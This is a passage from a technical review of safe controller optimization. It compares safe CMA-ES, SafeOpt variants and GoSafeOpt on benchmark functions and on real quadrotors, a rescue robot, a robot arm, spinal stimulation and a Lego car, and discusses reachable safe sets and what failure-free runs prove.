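*CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* tests the method on four formulas with known optima, where lower scores are better:

- The sphere adds up the squares of all the parameters.
- The ellipsoid does the same but gives the last parameter a million times the weight of the first.
- The reversed ellipsoid gives the first parameter the largest weight.
- The Rosenbrock function has a curved valley.

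The experimenters used versions with 5 and 20 parameters, each between −5 and 5, and made 50 runs for each setting. Every run began with ten safe seeds drawn at random from the safe part of the space.

The experiments compared safe CMA-ES with plain CMA-ES, a version that uses a standard method for ordinary constraints, and a version that uses violation avoidance. The violation-avoidance version drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and tested a random selection of those whose nearest previously tested neighbour was safe. If too few candidates passed this filter, the run ended.

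In the first test, a candidate was unsafe if its score was worse than the median for the whole space, so about half of the space was unsafe. Each run had 1,000 trials. With five parameters, safe CMA-ES optimized every function, and more than 75% of its runs had no unsafe trial. Adding violation avoidance to plain CMA-ES made little difference.

With 20 parameters, safe CMA-ES made some unsafe trials early in its runs on the ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions, but only safe ones after that. According to the paper, this was probably because a Gaussian process in 20 dimensions is unreliable with so little data. With a safety budget of zero, the first unsafe trial would have ended the search.

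The filter's effect on speed varied between the two test functions. On the 20-parameter sphere, safe CMA-ES improved somewhat more slowly than the other methods, which the paper attributes to an overestimate of L. On the 20-parameter ellipsoid, it improved faster. In this test, safe controllers also score well, so moving a candidate towards one tends to improve its score.

In the second test, a candidate was safe if its first parameter was zero or less. All four functions have their optimum where every parameter is zero, which is on the safety boundary. The runs were much longer, up to 50,000 trials with five parameters and 200,000 with 20. In every setting, at least half of the safe CMA-ES runs had no unsafe trials, while the other methods kept running unsafe trials throughout.

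On every function except the sphere, safe CMA-ES needed more trials than the other methods throughout the run, and on the 20-parameter reversed ellipsoid it needed almost twice as many. Violation avoidance failed to optimize either the reversed ellipsoid or the Rosenbrock function. The geometry of the two ellipsoids fits the theory. At a point where all 20 parameters are equally far from zero, the angle between the direction of fastest improvement and the shortest line to the boundary is about 29 degrees on the reversed ellipsoid and almost 90 degrees on the ordinary ellipsoid, where the first parameter has almost no weight. However, the experiment did not test the theory, because safe CMA-ES also adapts the shape of its cloud and projects candidates towards tested controllers instead of straight onto the boundary.

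On the sphere, safe CMA-ES made little progress at first, because an overestimate of L made its initial step size too small. With the default settings, the search starts with a spread of 2, so the safety reading changes by 2 per rescaled unit and the correct L is 2. The method's first estimate of L is at least 100, which is 50 times too high. For a five-parameter seed whose first parameter is −2.5, this makes the initial step size about 0.016, whereas with the correct L, 0.82 would meet the same 90% rule. Later estimates of L have no such minimum, but the step size first has to grow back.

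**Other safe methods.** The third test compared safe CMA-ES with existing safe optimization methods, using the first test's definition of safety. Two of them, SafeOpt and modified SafeOpt, were dropped because their grids made computing time rise too steeply with the number of parameters.

The swarm-based version of SafeOpt could handle more parameters but failed to improve the score on the ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions. The paper attributes this to the method's Gaussian process, which works in the original parameters and could not model these landscapes accurately. Safe CMA-ES got more reliable estimates by fitting its model in the rescaled parameters.

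The experimenters also tried three weights for safe neighbours in violation avoidance. Violation avoidance made more unsafe trials than safe CMA-ES. The strictest weight still let unsafe trials through, and its 20-parameter runs ended early because too few candidates passed the filter.

Safe CMA-ES corrects L upward while it has few data, and the experimenters varied the strength of this correction. Without it, unsafe trials occasionally occurred on the five-parameter ellipsoid. On the 20-parameter ellipsoid, a stronger correction prevented some unsafe trials without slowing the search. On the 20-parameter sphere, a stronger correction slowed the search, and no unsafe trials occurred at any strength. Engineers with a new machine would not know in advance which of these functions it resembles.

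On these smooth, noiseless formulas, the filter sped up some searches and slowed others. The factor of two is not a reliable estimate for a real robot.

### When a filter speeds up the search

A filter saves trials if it refuses a smaller share of the improvements than of the other candidates. Suppose 5% of the candidates would improve on the best controller so far, and the filter refuses half of all candidates. If it refuses no improvements, 10% of the trials bring an improvement, and the search needs half as many trials per improvement as it would without the filter. If it refuses half of the improvements, the share stays at 5%, and the filter adds computation without saving trials. If it refuses 80% of them, the share falls to 2%, and the search needs two and a half times as many trials per improvement as it would without the filter.

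The first case is likely when safe controllers also tend to perform well. A drone that keeps crashing into walls will not complete its course quickly, so a filter that refuses controllers that cause crashes also removes poor ones. The lethal strings of Allmendinger and Knowles are the extreme case, since they were lethal because their fitness was low. Where speed and safety conflict, as they might for the robot with the long stride, more of the improvements lie near or beyond the safety limit, and the filter is more likely to refuse them.

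The effect on speed also depends on the type of certificate. A Lipschitz filter rejects candidates that are too far from tested controllers, even if they would work well. If the safe seeds are poor and much better controllers lie far away, it rejects many of the moves that would help most. Later, when the search makes small adjustments around a good controller with a wide safety margin, the filter may reject almost nothing.

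A filter that requires more trials can still shorten the project if breakages cause long delays. Suppose a trial takes one minute, 1% of unfiltered trials break the robot, and each repair takes a day. An unfiltered search of 1,000 trials then takes about 17 hours of testing and ten days of repairs. If a filter doubles the number of trials and prevents the breakages, the search takes about 33 hours.

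## How filtering limits the solutions that can be found

A filter may slow a search without stopping it from finding the best controller, but it can also put good controllers out of reach however many trials the machine runs. This happens most easily when certificates come from earlier trials, because the search can then certify only controllers close to those it has already run.

### The reachable safe set

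Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, the paper that introduced SafeOpt, ask what the best result of any safe search could be. They assume that the search knows only some safe seeds, the Lipschitz constant L and its own noisy readings. However often it repeats a trial, it learns a controller's value only to within some error ε. From a set S of safe controllers, it can then certify

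R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

Here f is both the score and the measure of safety, and h is the safety threshold. The search can run the newly certified controllers and apply the rule again. The reachable safe set is all the controllers it has certified once the rule adds no more.

If its confidence bounds hold, SafeOpt is guaranteed to find, in a finite number of trials, a controller whose score is within ε of the best in this set. A better safe controller may exist outside the set, but a search with only this knowledge can never certify it as safe.

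Later papers define the set differently but keep the same goal. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines it using only the predictions of a Gaussian process, without a Lipschitz constant. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes its version as the largest set that any safe learning algorithm can explore, which is true only of algorithms with the same information. Engineers who also have a model of the machine, or a backup controller, can sometimes explore a larger set.

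### Three losses

Suppose a wheeled robot has to drive past a post. Its controller has one parameter, x, the sideways position in metres at which the robot passes. The post is at 0, and the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from it. Walls limit x to between −2 and 2. The safe controllers therefore form two intervals, from −2 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2. The fastest route passes at 0.3, which is too close to the post. It scores 10 points, and the score falls by one point for every 0.1 m away from 0.3.

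The safe seed passes on the left, at −1.2. Moving the route by 1 m changes the clearance by at most 1 m, so L is 1. The readings are accurate to 0.1 m, so the seed's safety margin of 0.7 m certifies every controller within 0.6 m of it. After another trial at −1.8, the certified interval runs from −1.9 to −0.6, and no further trial can extend it.

| Controller | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best reachable | −0.6 | 1 |
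| Best safe on the left | −0.5 | 2 |
| Best safe overall | 0.5 | 8 |
| Best if safety did not matter | 0.3 | 10 |

The search loses one point because its certificate is conservative, six because unsafe controllers block it from reaching the right-hand interval, and two because the fastest controller is unsafe.

Engineers can use better sensors or a more accurate model to reduce the number of safe controllers that the filter rejects out of caution, such as the drone controller with a gain of 2.4.

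No filter can recover the last two points without admitting unsafe trials. The theorem that a sufficiently permissive override does not reduce performance still allows this loss, because its baseline is the best controller that is always safe. To recover the points, the engineers would have to change which behaviors are dangerous, perhaps by padding the post. The loss cannot occur if one function measures both performance and safety, as in SafeOpt's original version, because the highest-scoring controller is then always safe.

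A better estimate of L does not help the search get past the post. If L is correct, every controller within a safe radius is safe, so the radius can never extend across the post. The same holds with many parameters, because every controller on the straight line between a tested controller and one certified by that test is also within the safe radius. An unbroken path of safe controllers therefore connects everything in the reachable set to a seed.

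Whether two safe regions are separate also depends on which parameters the search can change. If the robot's controller also set the driving distance, the search could shorten the drive until the robot stopped short of the post, move the route to the post's other side, and then lengthen the drive again.

A required safety margin can separate regions too. If the only passage between two regions has a margin of 5 cm and the certificate requires 10 cm, the search cannot use it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a smaller margin can merge regions, but its guarantee covers only the part reachable from the starting policies. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), which learns a model of the machine as it explores, likewise excludes safe policies that it could discover only by running possibly unsafe ones. *Safe Bayesian optimization across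 noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves convergence only to the best reachable controller.

### Why Gaussian processes stay local

In principle, modified SafeOpt can certify a controller beyond an unsafe gap because it relies only on a Gaussian process. But *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves that the method's reach is limited. Far from any tested controller, the model returns to its initial prediction and uncertainty. If the initial prediction is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the cautious bound with β = 2 is −2, so a filter with a threshold of 0 refuses the controller. It does so under any rule for choosing the next trial, unless the engineers set up the model to treat untested controllers as safe from the start.

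Li and colleagues illustrate the limit with a function of one parameter that has two safe intervals. They fit the model to ten noisy readings from one interval and get a length scale of about 0.126. Their theorem shows that, with this length scale, no controller more than about 0.56 from the tested ones can pass the safety filter. The intervals are more than 0.7 apart, so the search never enters the other one. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and in the example the search explored even less.

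Sui and colleagues' experiments suggest that this loss can matter. They drew 100 random functions of two parameters from a Gaussian process and started searches from 100 random safe seeds on each. GP-UCB, an algorithm without a safety constraint, found better solutions on average than the best reachable one. Those solutions were also safe, because score and safety were the same function, but GP-UCB ran unsafe candidates too. Among the safe algorithms, SafeOpt did better than Safe-UCB, which sometimes failed to test low-scoring candidates at the edge of the safe set that would have allowed it to reach better ones.

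### A benchmark with isolated peaks

Kim and colleagues compared six algorithms in their 2022 benchmark. Four use Gaussian processes: SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and modified versions of both that do not need L. The other two are an evolutionary algorithm with violation avoidance and the same algorithm without a filter. Each run had 100 trials of a noisy formula with two parameters, and each setting had 20 runs. The algorithms started from two or ten safe seeds. The main tests did not limit the number of unsafe trials.

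On the sphere, which has a single peak, only the best 5% of the space was safe. All the methods generally improved faster with ten seeds than with two. The evolutionary methods also made more unsafe trials with ten seeds, because the number of seeds set the population size and a population of two explored very little. Most of the Gaussian-process methods made fewer unsafe trials with ten seeds, because they could fit a more accurate model. The modified versions reached better scores than the originals but made more unsafe trials. Violation avoidance made little difference.

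The other formula, the Styblinski-Tang function, has one peak in each quarter of the space, with heights of about 78, 64, 64 and 50. At the lower safety threshold, 35% of the space was safe, and safe ground connected the three highest peaks but not the lowest. At the higher threshold, 25% was safe and all four peaks were isolated. The table shows which algorithms moved from their starting peaks to better ones when they had ten seeds and no limit on unsafe trials.

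| Location of the seeds | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak | none | none |
| One middle peak | modified Safe-UCB | none |
| Both middle peaks | both evolutionary methods, modified Safe-UCB | both evolutionary methods |

No algorithm escaped when all its seeds were in one isolated region. Even the evolutionary algorithm without a filter stayed on the lowest peak, so the filters were not the only obstacle. Its mutations had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the peaks are more than five units apart, and recombining two parents from the same peak usually produces a child on that peak.

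With seeds on both middle peaks, the evolutionary methods could reach the highest peak even when it was isolated. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the more varied information in the seeds. Recombination probably accounts for much of the effect. The middle peaks lie near (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9), so a child that takes its first parameter from one parent and its second from the other can land near the highest peak, at about (−2.9, −2.9). This works because the formula adds up a separate term for each parameter. The parameters of a real controller usually interact, so mixing those of two safe controllers is less likely to produce a better one.

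The same recombination can be dangerous, because the other child lands near the lowest peak, where little of the area is safe at the higher threshold. Overall, the evolutionary methods found better solutions than the Gaussian-process methods at that threshold but made more unsafe trials than most of them.

SafeOpt and Safe-UCB hardly improved on their seeds. Their L was the steepest slope on the grid, found far from the safe regions at the edges of the space, where the formula changes by more than 170 per unit. With an L of 170, even a seed on top of a middle peak would have a safe radius of less than a quarter of a unit, in a space ten units wide. The estimate of L was correct, but it made the filter far too cautious where the algorithms were searching.

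*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* describes the same problem for the norm, which measures how abruptly a function changes and which SafeOpt needs for its confidence bounds. The method estimates the norm separately in small cubes of the parameter space, so the search can take longer steps in cubes where the function changes gradually, even if it changes abruptly elsewhere. This reduces the loss from caution but does not help the search cross unsafe regions.

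Kim and colleagues also ran tests that ended at the first unsafe trial. On the sphere, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still converged efficiently, helped by the exact value of L. On the function with four peaks, tested with ten seeds and the higher threshold, violation avoidance now did far worse because its first unsafe trial usually came early. The modified versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB now performed best, although modified SafeOpt tended to settle on a nearby peak.

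These tests are too small to show how often a filter will confine a search on a real machine, but they do show that the choice of method depends on the safety budget. Engineers who chose violation avoidance for its results with unlimited unsafe trials could lose an irreplaceable machine early in the search. The benchmark tested only budgets of zero and unlimited, so it does not show which method is best with a budget of, for example, three unsafe trials.

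### What unsafe trials can contribute

An evolutionary algorithm with ordinary feasibility constraints can pass through infeasible solutions on the way to better ones, because it often only lowers their scores. In a simulation of the robot and the post, a search with a mild penalty could follow the rising score from −0.5 to 0.3, through the unsafe interval, and then move on to the safe controller at 0.5. On the real robot, the same route would cause several collisions.

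Violation avoidance did worse with a budget of zero unsafe trials, which is some evidence for this benefit, because the only change was that the search could no longer continue after an unsafe trial. This result does not show how much of the drop came from losing unsafe candidates as stepping stones and how much from having fewer trials. The searches that began on the lowest peak show that being able to continue is not enough. The algorithm also needs large enough mutations, or parents in suitable places, to reach the other side of a gap.

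### Seeds, borrowed data and a safety budget

Engineers can give the search a safe seed in each region. SafeOpt's guarantee then applies to the best controller it can reach from any of the seeds. For the robot, one extra seed on the right would raise the best reachable score from 1 to 7. But the engineers have to know that the other region exists and have a safe controller there. Li and colleagues consider this demand on experts a practical difficulty of local exploration.

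Data from a similar machine or a simulator can take the place of extra seeds. Li and colleagues fit a joint Gaussian process to data from the old and new tasks, so that a safe result in the old task raises the predicted safety of the same controller in the new one. In their example with two intervals, data from an old task with a slightly different safety function let the model certify controllers in the interval that was previously out of reach. In their experiments, the method also explored several separate safe regions and needed fewer new trials. The certificate then depends on how closely the two tasks match. If the simulator leaves out a vibration that occurs only in the distant region, the search may go straight to controllers that cause it.

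Proving certificates from a model also avoids the problem, because a proof does not require a similar controller to have been tested already. Engineers with an adequate model of the robot could therefore certify routes on both sides of the post before the first trial.

With a safety budget above zero, the search can risk a jump. If 30% of the untried controllers are safe, a search that jumps at random has a 66% chance of finding a safe one before using up a budget of three failures. If only 1% are safe, the chance is 3%. Even a successful jump may land in a region with no better controllers.

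*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) makes such jumps less random. The filter accepts a controller if the upper confidence bound on the controller's safety, μ + βσ, is above the threshold, whereas SafeOpt uses the lower bound. The upper bound lets the search move between separate regions. The paper argues that the method is practical because knowledge of the task often limits the search to a space where a fair proportion of controllers are safe anyway.

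The safety guarantee is then much weaker. If the model is right, an accepted controller is safe with probability at least 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With β = 0.5, this minimum is only 31%. To guarantee 95%, engineers would have to set β to about −1.64, which turns the upper bound into a lower bound and makes the filter conservative again. The guarantee also applies to each trial separately, so the risk accumulates over the search.

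### How GoSafeOpt works

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, combine a filter with a runtime override. Their method, a form of Bayesian optimization, tries controllers that it cannot certify but keeps a backup controller ready during the trial. It does not need a model of the machine, because it learns the backups from its own safe trials:

1. In the local stage, the program runs SafeOpt from the safe seeds. It records the states that the machine passes through and which controller was running.
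2. When the safe set stops growing and the remaining uncertainty is small, the global stage begins. The program picks the most uncertain controller outside the safe set and starts a trial.
3. At every measurement, it checks whether a recorded controller could still take over safely. If none could be sure of doing so after the next time step, it switches to the best backup and marks the new controller as failed.
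4. If the trial ends without a switch, the new controller counts as safe and becomes a seed. The program returns to the local stage to explore around it.
5. As it learns more backups, the program checks the failed controllers again and makes some of them available for another trial. The search ends when no untried controllers remain outside the safe set.

A controller can serve as a backup for any state it has already passed through safely, because it will produce the same motion from that state however the machine reached it.

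To decide whether to continue, the program looks for a recorded state z_b that satisfies

ℓ_b ≥ L_z(‖z − z_b‖ + D)

Here z is the current state, and ℓ_b is a lower bound on the safety margin of the controller that passed through z_b. L_z limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and D is the farthest the machine can move between two measurements. If ℓ_b is 40 cm, L_z is 1 and D is 5 cm, the trial may continue while the robot is within 35 cm of the recorded state z_b. If the next measurement shows the robot farther away than that, it has moved at most 5 cm since the last check, so it is at most 40 cm from z_b and the backup is still safe.

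Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all trials are safe. The proof assumes that:

- The engineers have a safe seed, know the necessary Lipschitz constants and have a valid limit on the norm.
- They know D, and every trial starts from the same state.
- The measured state contains everything that affects the machine's later motion.
- Safety depends on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance from a wall, and not on a total that builds up.

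The last condition excludes limits on wear or energy use. The condition on the measured state fails if, for example, a motor gets hot and nobody measures its temperature, because a backup that worked with a cold motor may no longer work.

GoSafeOpt can find a near-optimal safe controller only if at least one controller in the same region keeps the machine close enough to recorded states throughout its trial. This condition isn't met in the example of the robot and the post, because a controller that steers to the right soon leaves the recorded routes on the left, so the backup takes over every time. GoSafeOpt helps when controllers with very different parameters move the machine in similar ways. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this is common, because good controllers tend to visit the same states as other safe ones.

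In one extreme example, the controller has a single gain between −6 and 5, with two separate safe intervals. The motion depends only on the size of the gain, not its sign, so backups learned in one interval work in the other. All the trials were safe. The search improved faster with five local trials before each global stage than with ten, but with only one, it could get stuck because it had learned too few backups.

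An earlier method, *GoSafe* (2021), also used backups to reach separate regions. It actively explored the machine's states on a grid, and Sukhija and colleagues consider it impractical for more than three state variables. GoSafeOpt records only the states its trials happen to visit, so it can handle larger systems.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues first tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The controller had two parameters and the arm's state had six variables. A grid search, which would have been too dangerous on real hardware, showed two separate safe regions. In 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt never left its starting region and hardly improved on its seeds. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid.

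About 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe (roughly four unsafe trials in 4,000), compared with 100% for SafeOpt. All the unsafe trials occurred in the local stage, where the program runs only certified controllers and has no backup. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt might have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

In a second simulated task, the arm followed a path and the controller had four parameters. GoSafeOpt did considerably better than swarm-based SafeOpt, and neither made an unsafe trial. GoSafeOpt's backups let it perform about as well as expected improvement with constraints, a method that discourages unsafe trials but allows them. That method made more than 15 unsafe trials per run on average.

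The hardware test used a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints, which had to follow a path close to a wall. The search adjusted three multipliers of the manufacturer's control gains, one for each direction, between 0 and 1.2, starting with all three at 0.6. GoSafeOpt and swarm-based SafeOpt each had three runs of 50 trials.

Neither method made an unsafe trial. In at least one of GoSafeOpt's global trials, the arm moved towards the wall until a backup took over and steered it away. GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers than swarm-based SafeOpt. The controller it chose used a multiplier of 1.2 in two directions and followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's setting of 1. Since 1.2 was the highest value allowed, a higher multiplier might have done better.

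This result is weaker evidence about separate safe regions than the simulation result, because nobody could map the safe set on the real arm. Swarm-based SafeOpt might have reached the same controllers with more trials. GoSafeOpt had no failures in 150 trials, which is compatible with an average failure rate of up to about 2% at 95% confidence.

The experiments also used a simplified version of the algorithm that started the global stage after a limited number of local trials and checked only some of the recorded states. This version loses the guarantee of finding the best discoverable controller. Sukhija and colleagues state that the changes preserve safety if the engineers choose suitable distances for switching to a backup. Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to help set these distances and the constant in the confidence bounds, and fine-tuned other settings in careful trials on the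 arm. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind the guarantee are hard to verify in practice.

An evolutionary search could use the same backups and generate the uncertain controllers through recombination or large mutations. Sukhija and colleagues did not test this combination.

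## Experiments on physical machines

The GoSafeOpt test on a robot arm is one of the few experiments in which a search with a safety filter ran on a real machine. Most of these searches used Bayesian optimization, often on small quadrotors. Evolutionary searches have also run on real robots, but without safety certificates.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, describe what they call the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. They tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with modified SafeOpt. The controller sets the drone's pitch angle u from its position x, its velocity ẋ and the target position r:

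u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ

The search could change only the gains k₁ and k₂. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move 1 m to a new position.

The program chose from 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The safe seed, with both gains at −0.4, was stable but performed poorly. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where its model's predictions were most uncertain, and made the drone unstable. Modified SafeOpt began with small changes to the seed, then took larger steps, and finally made small adjustments around the best controllers. None of its 30 trials fell below the safety threshold, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly.

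The threshold was a minimum performance score for the drone, set close to the seed's score. Berkenkamp and colleagues reasoned that an unstable drone would score much worse than a stable one if the trial was long enough. With the threshold so close to the seed's score, a trial could count as unsafe just because the drone flew badly, which makes the absence of unsafe trials more impressive. But this threshold cannot detect a danger that leaves the score unchanged, such as an overheating motor.

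Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the swarm-based version of SafeOpt on the same type of drone in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning* (2017). The drone flew in a circle 3 m across, with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. A particle swarm resembles an evolutionary population, but this one searched the Gaussian process's predictions, and the drone flew only the one controller that the program selected each time. Duivenvoorden and colleagues say that running the swarm itself on a real machine would be impractical because it needs so many evaluations.

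With two parameters, the search took 187 flights and reduced a measure of tracking error by 83.5%. It had found the best controller by the 43rd flight. To explore faster, the experimenters had chosen fairly long length scales, so in the model this measure changed gradually with the parameters. As a result, some flights broke the safety threshold. None crashed, but they would have exceeded a safety budget of zero. The experimenters had also set the threshold by experiment, which presumably took flights not counted in the 187.

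The researchers then added two parameters for vertical control and made the drone change altitude as it circled. After 100 flights the cost was 49.7% lower than at the start, even though this search began with the horizontal settings found in the first one. To save flights, they modeled the vertical and horizontal settings as affecting the cost independently, so the filter could miss dangerous combinations of the two.

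Engineers can also use a model to find a good safe seed. Manzoni and Lovera first designed a quadrotor controller with H∞ synthesis, a method from control theory that gives conservative but satisfactory performance over a wide range of conditions. They then used safe Bayesian optimization to tune it for a specific task. In tests that included a real quadrotor, the tuning reduced position error by up to 60%.

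All these searches assume that the same controller will keep behaving the same way, but this may stop being true if a drone's load changes or a part wears. Another variant of SafeOpt, tested on a real quadcopter, compares each new reading with the model's prediction. If the two differ too much, the program switches to a safe backup controller and starts exploring again. It can react only after a reading has shown the change, so the drone must still survive while that reading is taken.

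### A rescue robot and a cautious simulator

Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, trained a tracked search-and-rescue robot with movable front and back flippers to drive over a wooden pallet. Its controller set the two flipper angles from the tilt of the robot's body and the height of the ground about 20 cm ahead. The search had six parameters, three for each angle.

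The safety filter was a simulator that was allowed to reject safe controllers but never to accept one that would be unsafe on the real robot. To meet this requirement, Pecka and colleagues suggest either adding noise to the simulator's inputs and outputs or simulating several values of an uncertain quantity, such as the grip between the tracks and the ground, and using the worst result. A controller failed if the simulated robot tipped over, hit something too hard or struck an object with a delicate part, such as a sensor.

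The search method came from reinforcement learning, but like CMA-ES it moves a probability distribution towards the controllers that did well. In a simplified form with one safety test, each controller's weight in the update is proportional to

exp((R + γS) / η)

Here R is the distance the robot covered, and S is 1 for a safe controller and 0 for an unsafe one. The program calculates γ and η to keep the new distribution close to the old one and to make at least 80% of its controllers safe on average.

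In simulation, the share of safe controllers usually stayed below this target. Without the safety condition, that share soon fell almost to zero, because the robot crossed the pallet faster but hit the ground too hard. One search without the condition scored higher than any search with it.

Even a distribution that met the 80% target would have endangered the real robot in one run out of five, so the program separately checked each controller in the simulator before each real run. If a controller failed, the program drew another.

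After about 2,000 simulated runs, the robot made two rounds of ten real runs. The average score was 0.80 at the end of the simulated search, 0.73 in the first real round and 0.85 in the second. In the real rounds, the search used the simulator only to check safety and took its scores from the robot, so errors in the simulated scores could no longer affect it. Pecka and colleagues report that the learning process was safe.

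The twenty harmless runs do not prove that the simulator satisfied the rule. The engineers had estimated the robot's weights and friction by hand and assumed that the result was conservative enough. The runs are consistent with that assumption, but they would also be likely if the simulator occasionally accepted an unsafe controller.

### Spinal stimulation in animals and patients

SafeOpt's original tests used recorded data from 351 stimulations of rats, so the algorithm posed no risk to the animals. Each setting was four numbers giving the positions of two electrodes. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable safe set, while an algorithm without a safety constraint soon selected an unsafe setting.

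Desautels (2014) reports live experiments in which a Bayesian algorithm chose the spinal stimuli. In three animals, the algorithm did better than an expert human researcher by one measure and about as well by another. It searched for stimuli that produced strong responses, so the comparison is evidence of its performance more than of its safety.

A successor of SafeOpt later chose electrode patterns for a tetraplegic patient who was practising how to grip. It first enlarges the set of settings it can certify as safe, then searches that set for the best one. In 564 trials over ten weeks, it selected no unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, it had found patterns that worked better than the physicians' best choice.

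In these trials, the algorithm did not control the frequency or strength of the stimulation. The experimenters tested these separately, within a narrow range, which itself limited the danger. The method assumes that the patient's responses stay the same, but the therapy is meant to change them, so a pattern certified as safe in the first week might be unsafe in the tenth.

### Evolution on a Lego car

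Wahby and Hamann, in *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, ran an evolutionary search without a safety certificate on a real robot, a small Lego car that had to learn parallel parking. A computer on the car evolved neural networks that steered it using four ultrasonic distance sensors. The algorithm could add neurons and connections as well as change weights, so the number of parameters varied.

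The experimenters set three parking tasks and ran the search ten times on each, testing 30 networks in every generation. On the two easier tasks, each run had five generations, or 150 trials, and the average number of trials that ended in a collision was 81 on one task and 88 on the other. On the hardest task, each run had 300 trials, and an average of 144 ended in a collision. Altogether the car collided about 3,130 times in 6,000 trials. The best scores still rose on all three tasks, and evolution produced controllers that could park the car. The collisions did not stop the experiments, so the trials in which they happened were not unsafe by the formal definition.

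The car's only protection within the search was a fitness penalty for crashing. Wahby and Hamann tested eight penalty sizes in simulation, with 50 runs for each. With penalties of up to 1, evolution still found good controllers and there were fewer collisions, but a run of 1,800 trials still had more than 400. Larger penalties prevented more collisions but led to worse parking. A crash also ended the trial, which stopped some of the other penalties from accumulating, so a controller could gain by crashing early if the crash penalty was too small.

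Safety and performance are hard to reconcile in parking because the car has to get close to the walls. Wahby and Hamann considered limiting the car's acceleration, which would soften collisions but exclude some efficient controllers. They also considered a program that stops the car in dangerous situations, much like a runtime override, but this requires reliable sensors that cover the car's surroundings. The car's ultrasonic sensors often overestimated the distance to smooth walls at shallow angles, so a program that relied on them could have reacted too late.

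### Why evolution and certificates have stayed apart

No evolutionary search seems to have run on a physical machine with a formal safety certificate for every candidate. The 2021 survey by Kim and colleagues covers 18 algorithms for safe learning and optimization, and only two of the studies behind them are evolutionary. One is Allmendinger and Knowles's work on lethal strings, and the other introduced violation avoidance. Because violation avoidance sets no limit on distance, it is a heuristic, and even a failure-free run on a real engine would not have tested a certificate.

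The survey is too old to rule out later experiments, but the studies of safe CMA-ES, its binary successor and controllers evolved together with their proofs all used formulas or models of machines.

Kim and colleagues suggest that evolutionary algorithms are rare in this field because their plain forms generate very innovative candidates without first considering safety. Another reason is the number of evaluations on the real system, which Berkenkamp and colleagues describe as typically impractical for genetic algorithms. CMA-ES, with its default population for two parameters, would have completed only five generations in the 30 flights that modified SafeOpt needed.

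The number of trials is less of an obstacle when each one is short. The Lego car completed a run of 150 trials in about 19 minutes, including the time a person took to put it back at the start. These experiments suggest that researchers use evolution on robots that can survive many failures, and certificates on machines where a failure is expensive and trials are few. A sturdy robot with quick trials would be good for combining the two, because the experimenters could count the filter's mistakes without losing the machine.

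The rescue robot comes closest to such a combination. Its filter checks each controller separately, however the search proposed it, so the engineers could replace the search method with CMA-ES and keep the filter unchanged, as long as they watched for controllers that exploit errors in the simulator.

### How much a failure-free run proves

The table compares the robot experiments. Its last column gives the highest average failure rate compatible with a failure-free record at 95% confidence, if the trials are independent. For the 187 flights, only crashes count as failures, because some of those flights broke the safety threshold.

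| Machine | Study | Search | Parameters | Real trials | Failures | Compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Berkenkamp and colleagues | Bayesian | 2 | 30 | none | up to 9.5% |
| Quadrotor | Duivenvoorden and colleagues | Bayesian | 2 | 187 | no crashes | up to 1.6% |
| Quadrotor | Duivenvoorden and colleagues | Bayesian | 4 | 100 | none reported | up to 3.0% |
| Rescue robot | Pecka and colleagues | policy search | 6 | 20 | none reported | up to 14% |
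| Lego car | Wahby and Hamann | evolutionary | varied | 6,000 | about 3,130 collisions | – |

Even the lowest of these limits is too high for an irreplaceable machine. The trials within a search are also not independent, because each result influences what the program tries next. An engineer estimating whether the next search will finish safely should therefore count whole searches. After one failure-free search, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar searches with failures is 95%. After three, as in the GoSafeOpt test, it is still 63%.

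The risk can also vary greatly within a search. Suppose a search has 100 trials, and ten of them test controllers at the edge of the certified region. Each of these ten has a 5% risk of failure, and the other 90 have none. The average risk is only 0.5% per trial, but the search has a 40% chance of at least one failure. Adding trials in the middle of the region would lower the average without making the search safer. Reporting the number of trials at the edge is therefore more informative than reporting only the total.

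None of the robot searches that used a filter had more than six parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how well the same filters would work for a neural network with hundreds of weights.

### Laboratory safeguards and unreported damage

Experimenters rarely depend on a filter alone. When Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the drone's movement in one direction, separate controllers stabilized it in the other directions. In the circling experiment, an outer control loop kept the drone within the limits of the flight area. The Lego car's motor switched off after a collision. Tethers, padded floors, nets and people with emergency stop buttons serve the same purpose on other machines.

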